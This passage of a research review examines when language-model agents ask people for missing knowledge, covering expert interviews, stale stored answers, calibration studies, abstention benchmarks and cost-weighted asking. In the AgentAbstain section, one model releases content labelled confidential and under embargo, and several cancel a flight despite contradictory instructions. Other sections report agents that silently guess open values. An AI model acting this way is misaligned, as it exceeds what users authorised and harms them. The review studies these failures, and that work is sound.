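A team could collect experts' answers before the agent starts work, so that experts can choose a convenient time and no later task has to wait for a reply. *Expert Mind* (2026), a system for preserving knowledge in the energy sector, combines structured interviews with sessions in which experts think aloud as they solve problems. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) has a language model do the interviewing, starting with junior employees to avoid burdening their superiors.

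But interviews take a lot of work. According to *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), people have to analyse and organise the answers as well as collect them. This is one reason the paper infers experts' knowledge from their decisions instead. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) reports an interview about mammography that took only an hour, but calls this a realistic optimum, with a cooperative expert and a well-prepared interviewer. In another example from that paper, a language model's question about potential business partners left out a crucial aspect that an expert would have included. The resulting model of the expert's knowledge would still be consistent, so nobody would notice such an omission by looking at it.

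Experts also can't list everything they will need. In the study by Hasan et al., colleagues with years of file-system experience struggled with terms they had not foreseen. To list them all, they would have had to read every sentence in thousands of documents, which is the work the program was meant to do. And Compton et al. note that experts' answers become speculative when they are asked about situations they have never faced.

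In the TikTok Pay test, an agent with the same amount of expert knowledge stored in advance found 130 matches, nine fewer than ARIA, and raised about 660 more false alarms. This agent also couldn't update its store or resolve conflicts, so the timing of the questions may account for only part of the difference. Interviews still provided about two-thirds of the gain in matches. It seems sensible to interview experts briefly about the most common cases and have the agent ask about the rest as it works.

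### Answers that go out of date

A stored answer can be out of date within a month. If the agent keeps both the old and the new version, an ordinary search can't distinguish them, because both match the request equally well. Murshed (2026) tested this in *StaleBench* on 468 facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

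Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 93% of the time. But the old version nearly always stayed among the top five results, and one of the two language models that read them gave worse answers than without sorting. Overwriting the old version worked better. It put the current version first 97% of the time and left no outdated versions alongside it. ARIA gets a similar effect by giving superseded rules a score of zero.

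Both methods depend on recognising that two statements concern the same fact. When later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, overwriting by exact name put the current fact first only 17% of the time. Overwriting by a similarity threshold did so 51% of the time, down from 86%. ARIA also uses a similarity threshold to choose which statements a language model checks for conflicts. If an engineer says that "fast turnarounds" now means under 24 seconds, ARIA might never compare this with its old rule about "quick stops".

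Some changes make an answer obsolete without mentioning its subject. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. An assistant that remembers both should not suggest a cycling route. The best model they tested in spring 2026 handled 55% of such questions correctly. In racing, a lower speed limit in the pit lane would make every stop longer and the 25-second limit useless, though nobody has redefined "quick". When an agent asks the expert for the time limit, it could guard against this by also asking what would cause it to change.

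The other systems do less to keep stored answers from going out of date. ROLEX only adds entries. AdaptBot stores temporary facts, such as where the onion is, separately from lasting ones, such as whether onions can be fried. It can correct either kind when a plan fails. *Supersede* (2026) reports that the memory features of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now rewrite stored facts in the background to keep them current, but the companies have released no methods or tests that would let others judge these features.

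### Answers applied too widely

A rule can also be up to date but wrong for the case at hand. For example, the engineer's limit for "quick" may apply only to dry races, and the engineer may not mention this until it rains. In ROLEX's worst translations, using the wrong lexicon entry caused 23% of the wrong terms in logic and 16% in Python.

ARIA addresses this by asking follow-up questions when a new rule conflicts with an old one, as with Zhang and Zang. But its statuses are too coarse to record the result. In one of the paper's examples, an expert accepts a match on birth year alone for terrorism-financing sanctions. ARIA marks an older, stricter rule for all sanctions lists as potentially outdated, although that rule may still apply to other kinds of sanctions.

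*SynAct* (2026) limits each rule's scope from the start. An expert, played in the experiments by a Claude model, writes the rule from a few important decisions, and the agent applies it only when a new failure matches the same error pattern. Ripple-down rules similarly limit each exception to the path through the rules where the error occurred.

Compton and colleagues added a warning for unfamiliar cases. The program records the values from all the cases each rule has handled, such as the range of patients' test results, and calls for a check when a new case falls outside them. When the group rebuilt a 600-rule medical system this way, the program warned of every error but also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. In larger trials with a simulated expert, it caught many errors but not all. An agent could apply the same method to the pit-stop limit and ask again the first time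 a request concerns a wet race or a new circuit.

### An expert's mistake, repeated

A mistake in an expert's answer spoils one task if the agent uses the answer once, but every later task that relies on it if the agent stores it. ARIA, ROLEX and AdaptBot all assume that the expert is right. In ARIA, a wrong answer enters the store as valid and up to date, and it may cancel a correct rule. The next time ARIA questions itself, it finds a recent rule that supports its decision, which will tend to raise its confidence and stop it from asking the expert. The TikTok Pay test couldn't reveal such mistakes because it counts the experts as perfectly accurate, presumably because their decisions were the answer key.

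Ripple-down rules can make a mistake harder to remove. The program rejects any new rule that would change the conclusion for a stored case. This prevents a careless correction from changing correct conclusions, but it also preserves any that the expert got wrong.

In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an organisation's official policy takes precedence over lessons the agent stored from earlier conversations. The agent can correct incomplete lessons, and it reports afterwards which lessons were relevant. Giving policy precedence helps where an official rule exists, but many gaps arise because nobody has written the rule down.

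For such gaps, a second opinion is often worth the time. Suppose an expert is wrong 10% of the time, and 30 later requests will rely on the answer, each needing 20 minutes of rework if it is wrong. The expected rework is 60 minutes, so a 5-minute question to another expert saves time on average if it catches one in ten wrong answers. ARIA asks again only when two answers conflict, so it would never ask for a second opinion on an answer that nothing in its store contradicts, however many decisions depend on it.

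## Whether models can tell what they do not know

An agent can ask for a missing fact only if something signals that the fact is missing. Three of the four proposals (cost calculations, trained judgement and ARIA) rely on the model's assessment of itself for that signal. The fourth is to wait for a failure and treat that as the signal.

An agent can detect a gap in its knowledge without acting on it. It detects the gap if the missing fact shows up in its confidence or reasoning, such as a remark that the request gives no limit for "quick". It acts on the gap if it then asks, searches or stops. An agent that detects the gap and carries on may only need clearer instructions, while one that doesn't detect it needs more training or an outside check. Most experiments record only what the agent did, so they don't show whether it detected the gap.

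### Three measures of confidence

*Token probabilities* are the probabilities a language model gives to every possible next token each time it writes one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. For a longer answer, researchers multiply or average the probabilities of its tokens. This requires no extra computation from the model, but a correct answer can score low just because there are many ways to word it.

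*Stated confidence* is the number a model gives when asked how likely it is to be right. It can cover a whole task, including one the model hasn't started. But the number is more generated text, and it may carry no information. In Pathak and Krishna's robot tests, for example, one model always stated 100% confidence.

*Agreement* is the share of repeated answers that match. Suppose a model writes the pit-stop query ten times and uses a limit of 25 seconds in four attempts, 30 seconds in four and 45 seconds in two. No limit appears in more than 40% of the attempts, which is a clear sign that the model doesn't know the right one. But the model has to do the work ten times to measure this.

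All three measures can miss a gap that the model has filled with a false assumption. Suppose the model assumes that a quick pit stop lasts under three seconds. It may write "3" with a probability of 97%, say that it is 95% sure, and write "3" in all ten attempts. These results show how firmly the model holds its assumption and don't depend on what the engineer means by "quick". A more specific question, such as how likely the engineer is to use the same limit, might lower the model's stated confidence, but whoever asks it must already suspect that the limit is wrong.

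### Forecasting success and failure

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study, showed that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and could estimate the probability that their own answers were correct, according to *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026). But an agent usually has to work without the list of possible answers that a multiple-choice question provides.

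Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, while the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

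In the second experiment, each model received nine paid contracts in a row. It earned $1 for a solved task, lost $1 for a failed one and could decline any contract. It could also see the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that perfectly predicted which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

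All the models stayed overconfident, even after failing about half the time. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had started to decline tasks it already considered doubtful, but it was no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. All the models made roughly rational choices given their own estimates of success, so the main problem was the estimates. An agent with a record of past failures may therefore become more cautious without getting better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

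In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 longer software tasks and made a new forecast after every tool call. Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their forecasts distinguished successes from failures better after the first few steps, but later became worse at this than at the start because their confidence kept rising on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing successes from failures after finishing than after the first step. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

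Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall during most runs, whether the work was going well or badly. The two studies disagree about the direction of the trend, but in both, a change in confidence late in a task was not a good reason to ask for help. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may forecast better. The forecasts also covered every cause of failure, including lack of skill, so a model could learn to forecast well and still overlook an undefined word.

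### Clues in the wording

Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested how well models decide when to look something up. They wrote 200 questions with widely known answers, such as which agreement regulates trade in conventional arms. They wrote another 200 about facts from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training had ended. One of these was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "not enough information". The models could use their makers' web search.

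Two of the five models, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, appeared to identify the limits of their knowledge very well. They searched on at least 90% of the news questions but only 1% of the others. Without a search tool, all five models chose "not enough information" for 43 to 77% of the news questions and at most 0.5% of the well-known ones.

However, 58% of the news questions contained a clue such as "2025", "November" or "recent", compared with one of the 200 well-known questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98 to 99% of the news questions with such a clue and on 77 to 82% of those without one, so part of what looked like self-knowledge was a response to the wording. These clues don't explain all of it, because the models still searched far more often on news questions without a clue than on well-known ones. But the news questions without a clue also tended to concern one specific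 event, which may itself be a clue.

Often nothing in a request indicates that it depends on private domain knowledge. The gold price on a particular day looks like something a model would have to check, but "quick" looks like an ordinary word even when a company gives it a special meaning. A model that searches at the right times may therefore still fail to ask about a company's vocabulary.

The study was small, with one run per question, and it had several technical faults. The program recorded a search on every question for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether or not the model searched, and Pathirage and Srijomkwan couldn't interpret the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most models were told to search only for current or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini was not.

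### Detecting a gap without acting on it

The fifth model, Mistral Small, searched on only 39 of 191 news questions and answered 38 of those correctly. On 90 of the other 152, it chose "not enough information" instead of searching. It almost never chose that option on the well-known questions, so a general habit of choosing it is unlikely to be the explanation. The model probably detected many of the gaps in its knowledge but did not search to fill them. The instruction to limit searches may have contributed, although Grok 4 Fast received the same instruction and searched readily.

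Agents with many tools show a similar weakness. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces and services. The two tasks in a pair are the same except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as removing a necessary detail. An agent passes only if it completes the sound task and refuses or asks for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act can expect at most 25%.

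Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. On average, the models handled 81% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59% of the altered ones. The results varied greatly with the kind of problem:

| What was wrong with the altered task | Pairs passed, average of 17 models |
|---|---|
| The agent lacked a necessary tool | 67% |
| A necessary tool failed | 56% |
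| The request lacked a detail | 51% |
| The request was ambiguous | 39% |
| The request contradicted itself | 33% |
| The agent found conflicting evidence | 28% |

A missing tool is the easiest problem to spot because the agent has a list of its tools but no list of the details a request should contain.

When the problem became apparent only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned evidence of it. This suggests that many agents noticed the problem and continued anyway, but doesn't prove it, because a model can receive text without using it. Some transcripts give clearer evidence that the model noticed. GPT-5.4 repeated a label that marked a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. Seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

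More capable models were not reliably better at stopping. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly on the altered tasks, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing sound tasks but worse at stopping. Liu and colleagues gave a refusal the same credit as a question, so their scores measure whether an agent held back, not whether it would have asked for the right fact.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) took moments from the middle of recorded runs and replaced the description of the goal with "xxxx". The models could still see their earlier actions, the current situation and the available moves, and their instructions explicitly allowed them to ask a question. GPT-5.6-Sol asked about the task in 19% of responses in a household simulation, 63% in a science simulation and 5% in an online shop. In nearly all the other responses,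 it took an action. Most of the other four models asked less often.

In the household simulation, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the situation suggested an obvious next move, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or destination. For example, an agent holding a book beside a shelf will tend to put the book on the shelf, although the user may want it on the desk. Some of these actions were probably harmless, and a person might also open a cupboard while wondering what the task was. But in some responses the model mentioned that the task was missing and still acted, which is direct evidence that it detected the gap without addressing it.

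Liu and colleagues looked for a cause in training. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce recorded actions, and it can often predict the next action from the current situation without using the goal. As the researchers trained seven models this way, the models' attention shifted from the goal to the current situation. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what a model uses, so the researchers also replaced the goal with one that made the recorded action wrong. With more training, the models more often took the recorded action despite the new goal. For example, one model restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put a phone in the drawer.

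### What KnowRL changes by training

Some kinds of training might improve a model's sense of its own limits. Kale and Dhami (2025) tried this in *KnowRL* without human labels. The model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible, then judges eight times whether it could do each one. In reinforcement learning, its reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority, so seven matching judgements out of eight give a reward of 0.875.

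Kale and Dhami trained two small models for 30 rounds. They tested each model by having it generate feasible and infeasible tasks, then checking whether its later judgements of those tasks matched its original labels. Agreement rose from 33.6% to 43.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.2% to 48.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper's headline gain of 28% is relative to Llama's starting score. On an outside collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, F1 scores rose by about seven percentage points for Llama and about six for Qwen.

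The outside test matters more, because the training rewards agreement between a model's repeated judgements, whether or not they are true. A model that judges the pit-stop count feasible eight times out of eight, because it always assumes three seconds, gets the full reward. Kale and Dhami also saw models learn to invent tasks with keywords that made agreement easy, and had to filter these tasks out. KnowRL makes a model's view of its limits steadier and somewhat more accurate, but it doesn't teach the model to ask a person for help.

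### How often current agents ask

Newer models rarely ask for missing information unless something prompts them to. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 74 tasks on websites, such as planning a trip or hiring a freelancer. A simulated user reworded each request to suit a character, for example a retired person with little technical knowledge, and often left out requirements. Each model could ask up to five questions per task. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked anything in more than 5% of runs.

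The models asked 609 questions in total. Of these, 24% concerned something the user had omitted, 53% concerned something the user had already said, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. These are the results for the two models that asked most and for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose questions were most often on target:

| Model | Asked about reworded information requests | Asked about original information requests | Total questions | Questions about an omitted requirement |
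|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 21.1% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 122 | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 2.6% | 65 | 42% |

GPT-6 Astra asked questions nearly as often when given the original requests, which stated every requirement, as when given the reworded ones. The rates are imprecise because there were only 38 original information requests, but they provide no evidence that missing requirements prompted its questions. DeepSeek's 65 questions addressed about 27 omitted requirements, while GPT-6 Astra's 158 questions addressed about 24.

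Some questions about stated requirements were reasonable, because some users had asked to review the work before the agent submitted anything, and agents then usually asked them to confirm. Li and colleagues also found that agents failed mainly by attempting what the user had said and getting it wrong. This happened in 60% of the runs that scored lower than with the original request, while 17% lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned.

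When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the reworded requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be due to chance. On information tasks, the share of requirements the user had stated by the end did not rise either, so the extra questions did not draw out the missing information. The simulated user also sometimes invented details, which limited how much any question could help.

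*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly whether agents ask for the right things. Its 130 tasks run on a simulated iPhone with a record of 3,051 past activities. The agent can work out some missing details from the record, such as the user's usual restaurant, but only the user knows others, such as the number of people coming tomorrow.

Claude Opus 5 asked for about 44% of the details that only the user knew, the largest share of any model, and Gemini 3.7 Flash asked for 11%, the smallest. Depending on the model, 60% to 77% of requests were for such a detail, and the rest were repetitive, irrelevant or already answered by the record. The agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable. They evidently respond better to a visible obstacle than to an absent fact, which gives some support to using failure as the trigger for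 asking.

Ning and colleagues read failed runs and found that agents missed these details in two ways. In a *silent guess*, the agent recognised that a value was open and chose one itself. In its written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking, then argued for a guess based on the user's past behaviour. In a *silent default*, the agent never treated the value as open. For example, an agent booking a round trip left the app's pre-filled dates in place.

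Telling the agent to look for gaps made a large difference. The researchers added a step in which the agent compared the request with the record, listed what it couldn't resolve and asked about it before starting:

| Model | Details requested, of those only the user knew | Requests that sought such a detail | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, normal | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
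| Claude Sonnet 5, with the extra step | 85.0% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, normal | 21.2% | 70.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with the extra step | 69.0% | 60.9% | 35.4% |

Sonnet 5 can therefore find most of these gaps when it looks for them, so its low normal rate can't be due mainly to an inability to recognise them. Its score on the combined measure that HiL-Bench uses rose from 36% to 57%, even though more than half of its requests were unnecessary. The forced question in PersonaCUABench had no such effect, perhaps because GPT-6 Astra only had to ask something, while the agents in iPrefBench first had to search for what was missing. Ning and colleagues also used everyday details such as dates and party sizes, which a model can recognise as necessary from general experience. It is harder for a model to recognise that it needs a company's private definition of a common word.

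### Claude Code in everyday use

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, reports more favourable results. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a blog post by the software company Cosmic. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Across all tasks, new users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%.

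Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons in samples of 500,000 turns and 500,000 interruptions. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
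| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude asks more questions on more complex tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but complex tasks also involve more decisions per turn, so an agent that asked at random, at a constant rate per decision, would also ask in more turns on those tasks.

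How often an agent asks doesn't show whether it asks when it needs to. Suppose 10 out of 100 turns contain a knowledge gap, and two agents each ask in 16 turns. One asks in all ten turns with a gap and in six others. The other picks its 16 turns at random and is likely to ask in only one or two of the ten. Both have the same asking rate, so only someone who knows which turns contain gaps can tell the agents apart.

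An agent's reasons for stopping don't show whether it needed to ask. A choice of approaches may depend on a preference that only the user knows, or the agent could have made the choice itself. A request for test results may provide information the agent lacks if only the user can run the test. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks.

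People's interruptions give some idea of what the agent missed. If each reason for stopping or interrupting was as common on the most complex tasks as overall, Claude Code stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in about 2.1% of turns on those tasks (13% of 16.4%), and people interrupted with missing context or corrections in about 2.3% (32% of 7.1%). By this rough estimate, people supplied context or corrections unprompted about as often as Claude Code asked for clarification. Some of the corrections must have concerned ordinary mistakes, so the number of missed gaps in this count is smaller. But the count also excludes gaps that neither side noticed.

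### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would separately measure, on the same tasks, whether a model detects that a fact is missing and whether it asks for it. Researchers could use pairs of tasks like those in AgentAbstain, in which one version lacks a fact that only a person holds, and remove clues such as dates from both versions. They could then compare the model's confidence on the two versions, check whether its reasoning mentions the missing fact, and count how often it asks about that fact. Only some of the missing facts should have a plausible default, such as three seconds for a pit stop.

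If confidence fell on the incomplete versions but the agents still didn't ask, developers could use that drop to weigh the burden of asking against the risk of a mistake, or could write a clearer instruction based on it. If confidence stayed the same, no confidence threshold for asking could help, and developers would need training or outside checks. The result may well depend on whether the model has a default to assume. It might be unsure without one but fully confident when it can fall back on a familiar number. Low confidence would then be a good reason to ask, but high confidence wouldn't be enough to justify going ahead.

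Data from everyday use would need a similar check. Engineers who know each project could review a sample of Claude Code's turns and mark the facts the agent lacked when it went ahead without asking. The sample could include turns that nobody interrupted, since people are least likely to interrupt over a wrong assumption that looks reasonable.

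## Whether models take costs into account when deciding to ask

An agent that knows its chance of being right must still weigh it against the costs, because the confidence it needs to act without asking rises as errors become more harmful. Supporters of an external calculation would leave this comparison to ordinary code. Telling the model the costs and letting it decide is simpler, and lets it consider circumstances that the code leaves out. In Pathak and Krishna's robot tests, small models failed to adjust properly to the penalty for a question. Two larger studies from 2026 tested the same ability, one with real decisions people had made and the other with quiz questions.

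### Thresholds that nobody chose

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how readily eight models hand a decision to a person. Their main tasks came from records of what people did: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. The model first made a prediction, then chose in a second turn whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person.

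Most prompts included a statistic that showed how reliable the prediction was likely to be, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers plotted how often each model asked at each level of accuracy, fitted a straight line, and read off the accuracy at which the model would ask half the time. They call this its *implicit threshold*. The prompts mentioned no costs, so the threshold shows the model's own habits. Each threshold also implies a ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a question:

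| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would ask more than half the time even when its prediction was certain to be right, which no ratio of costs could justify.

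Larger models were not consistently more or less willing to ask. The larger Qwen model asked more readily than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model asked less readily. If a team switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini without changing its instructions, its agent would go from treating an error as eleven times as bad as a question to treating it as twice as bad. Either ratio might suit some teams, but this team would not have chosen either one.

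To infer how accurate a model believes it is, the researchers removed the statistic and counted again how often the model asked. For example, if a model asked about 30% of loan applications without the statistic, and had also asked about 30% when the statistic implied 90% accuracy, they would conclude that it believes it is 90% accurate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). The models' average estimates of their accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%.

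This method is indirect. Some models' curves rise and fall instead of declining steadily, and a model may respond to the absence of a statistic as well as to its own uncertainty. Still, the errors in models' estimates of their accuracy on particular types of case look too large to dismiss. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 too high on toxic comments. High confidence also did not go with a low threshold. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its accuracy highest and had one of the highest thresholds.

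### Stating the costs and allowing time to reason

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking, which makes the right threshold 75%. They counted how often each model made the better choice between acting and asking:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
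| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change helped Qwen by itself. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate, but it also asked less often, so its choices about asking were no better. The sentence about costs helped only when the model had room to work out what followed from it. GPT-5-mini always does some reasoning, which may be why the sentence alone was enough to improve its choices. (The reasoning runs used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so these figures are less precise.)

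*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) found the same interaction in a game where one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can pick a box at once or look inside one first, which shrinks the prize by a known factor. If a look leaves 80% of the prize, the best policy is to pick at once when the likeliest box has an 85% chance of holding it, but to look first when that chance is 60%. Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94% of games when it had the probabilities and could reason, 20% when it had the probabilities but could not reason, and 23% when it could reason but did not have the probabilities.

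So even a small model can do the calculation when it has every number and room to reason. In real work, it has to supply one of the numbers itself. Ding and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B factual questions that it could answer directly or look up for a penalty. Without reasoning, it looked up 97.7% of them, regardless of the penalty. With reasoning, it looked up 61.4%, but its choices still depended only weakly on the penalty. It often answered if it could produce a plausible answer and searched if it couldn't. Giving it a corrected estimate of its own accuracy made it respond much more to the penalty, but its average score rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

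### What fine-tuning taught

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation. Each example showed how to subtract the accuracy given in the prompt from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio to get the expected cost of acting, and compare the result with 1, the cost of asking. At 91% accuracy and a ratio of 4, the expected cost of acting is 0.09 × 4, or 0.36, so the model should act. At a ratio of 20, it is 1.8, so the model should ask.

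The trained model chose correctly almost every time, including on the film task, which it had not trained on. Its only errors came in a borderline case where the two costs were equal. But when the researchers removed the accuracy statistic, its score fell from 100% to about 84% on the two tasks they checked. Its arithmetic was still right, but it made up the missing figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

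Even 84% overstates the model's ability, because the test used cost ratios from 2 to 50, and a rough estimate is good enough at the extremes. For example, any estimate between 75% and 85% leads the model to ask at a ratio of 50, where the threshold is 98%, and to act at a ratio of 2. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75% and the exact estimate matters, the model was right only 48 to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

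The training therefore taught the model a calculation but nothing about its own limits. A few lines of code could do the same calculation without training. Unlike that code, though, a trained model can read costs stated in ordinary language, since it handled several phrasings of them.

### Asking when it can only lose points

The second study removes the need to know anyone's accuracy. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a model could choose one of four answers or a fifth option, to consult an expert whose answer would count as its own. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0.

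The prompt gave the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), a fixed fee (0, 0.1 or 0.2 points) and a further charge for waiting (six values from 0 to 1.5 points), which made 54 conditions. The researchers measured each model's confidence separately, in a prompt that didn't mention an expert, and corrected it against past results. A model scores highest if it asks whenever its confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus the total charge. For example, it should ask when its confidence is below 70% if the expert is right 80% of the time and the total charge is 0.1 points.

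At the highest waiting charge, no estimate of confidence is necessary. With no fixed fee, the possible scores are:

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers alone | 1 | 0 |
| Model asks, waiting charge of 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Model asks, waiting charge of 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

In the last row, the best result from asking is worse than the worst result from answering alone, so a model should guess even if it has no idea of the answer and the expert is infallible. Yet all seven models still asked, on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

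Raising the waiting charge from 0 to 0.1 should have reduced asking by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four models it increased asking by 12 to 14 points. Six of the seven models asked more often at the highest charge than at no charge.

The models hardly responded to the expert's stated accuracy either. When asking was free, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 points, depending on the model. The observed changes ranged from a 4.3-point decrease to a 5.6-point increase.

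All seven models asked more often when they were less confident. With no waiting charge, they asked the expert about 38 to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and 0 to 52% of those in their most confident tenth. They seem to have used their confidence but largely ignored what the expert could provide and the charge for asking.

You and colleagues ran these tests with reasoning switched off and took each choice from the first symbol of the reply. Results from the first study and from Ding and colleagues suggest that reasoning would have prevented some of the errors. You and colleagues also kept only models that asked between 5% and 95% of the time when help from an 80% expert was free, which excluded any that almost never ask.

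A wider test of 46 models from nine developers, including some closed models, shows that losing points in this way is common but avoidable. The test used an 80% expert and no fixed fee. At the highest charge, 28 models asked clearly more than 5% of the time, and 16 of those asked clearly more than half the time. The other 18 models either rarely asked or had results too imprecise to tell.

### The effect of wording

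Point deductions have little effect on how often models ask, but wording has some. When You and colleagues deducted no points but added that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, five of the seven models asked more often, by up to 23 percentage points. Mentioning the expert's reply may draw a model's attention to the option of asking. This could also explain why the first small deduction increased asking, since stating a deduction also mentions the expert.

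Describing the same deduction as a wait instead of a plain cost also changed behaviour, in opposite directions for different models. In another test, the prompt gave the delay as a server's status, and the model had to convert seconds into points. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini asked on 69% of questions with no delay, 30% with a 20-second delay and 71% with a 150-second delay, even though each time it asked at the longest delay it would lose 1.5 points.

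Plain descriptions of a person's situation work better. In *LHAW* (2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 100 office and research tasks with details missing, three times each, and changed only a note about the user:

| Note about the user | Questions asked | Rise in share of task steps completed, thanks to asking |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
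| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy, not to be disturbed | 124 | 16.7 points |

A sensible assistant would produce the same order. The agent also cut the right questions first, asking about once per attempt when the missing detail was essential and the user was waiting, and about once in five attempts when it could infer the detail and the user was busy. But the notes contained instructions as well as descriptions. The first told the agent not to guess, and the last told it to interrupt only if it would otherwise get a fact wrong. Sonnet may simply have followed these instructions. This hardly matters to a developer, who can easily use such an instruction to make an agent ask more or less often, but the instruction doesn't set the threshold at any particular level.

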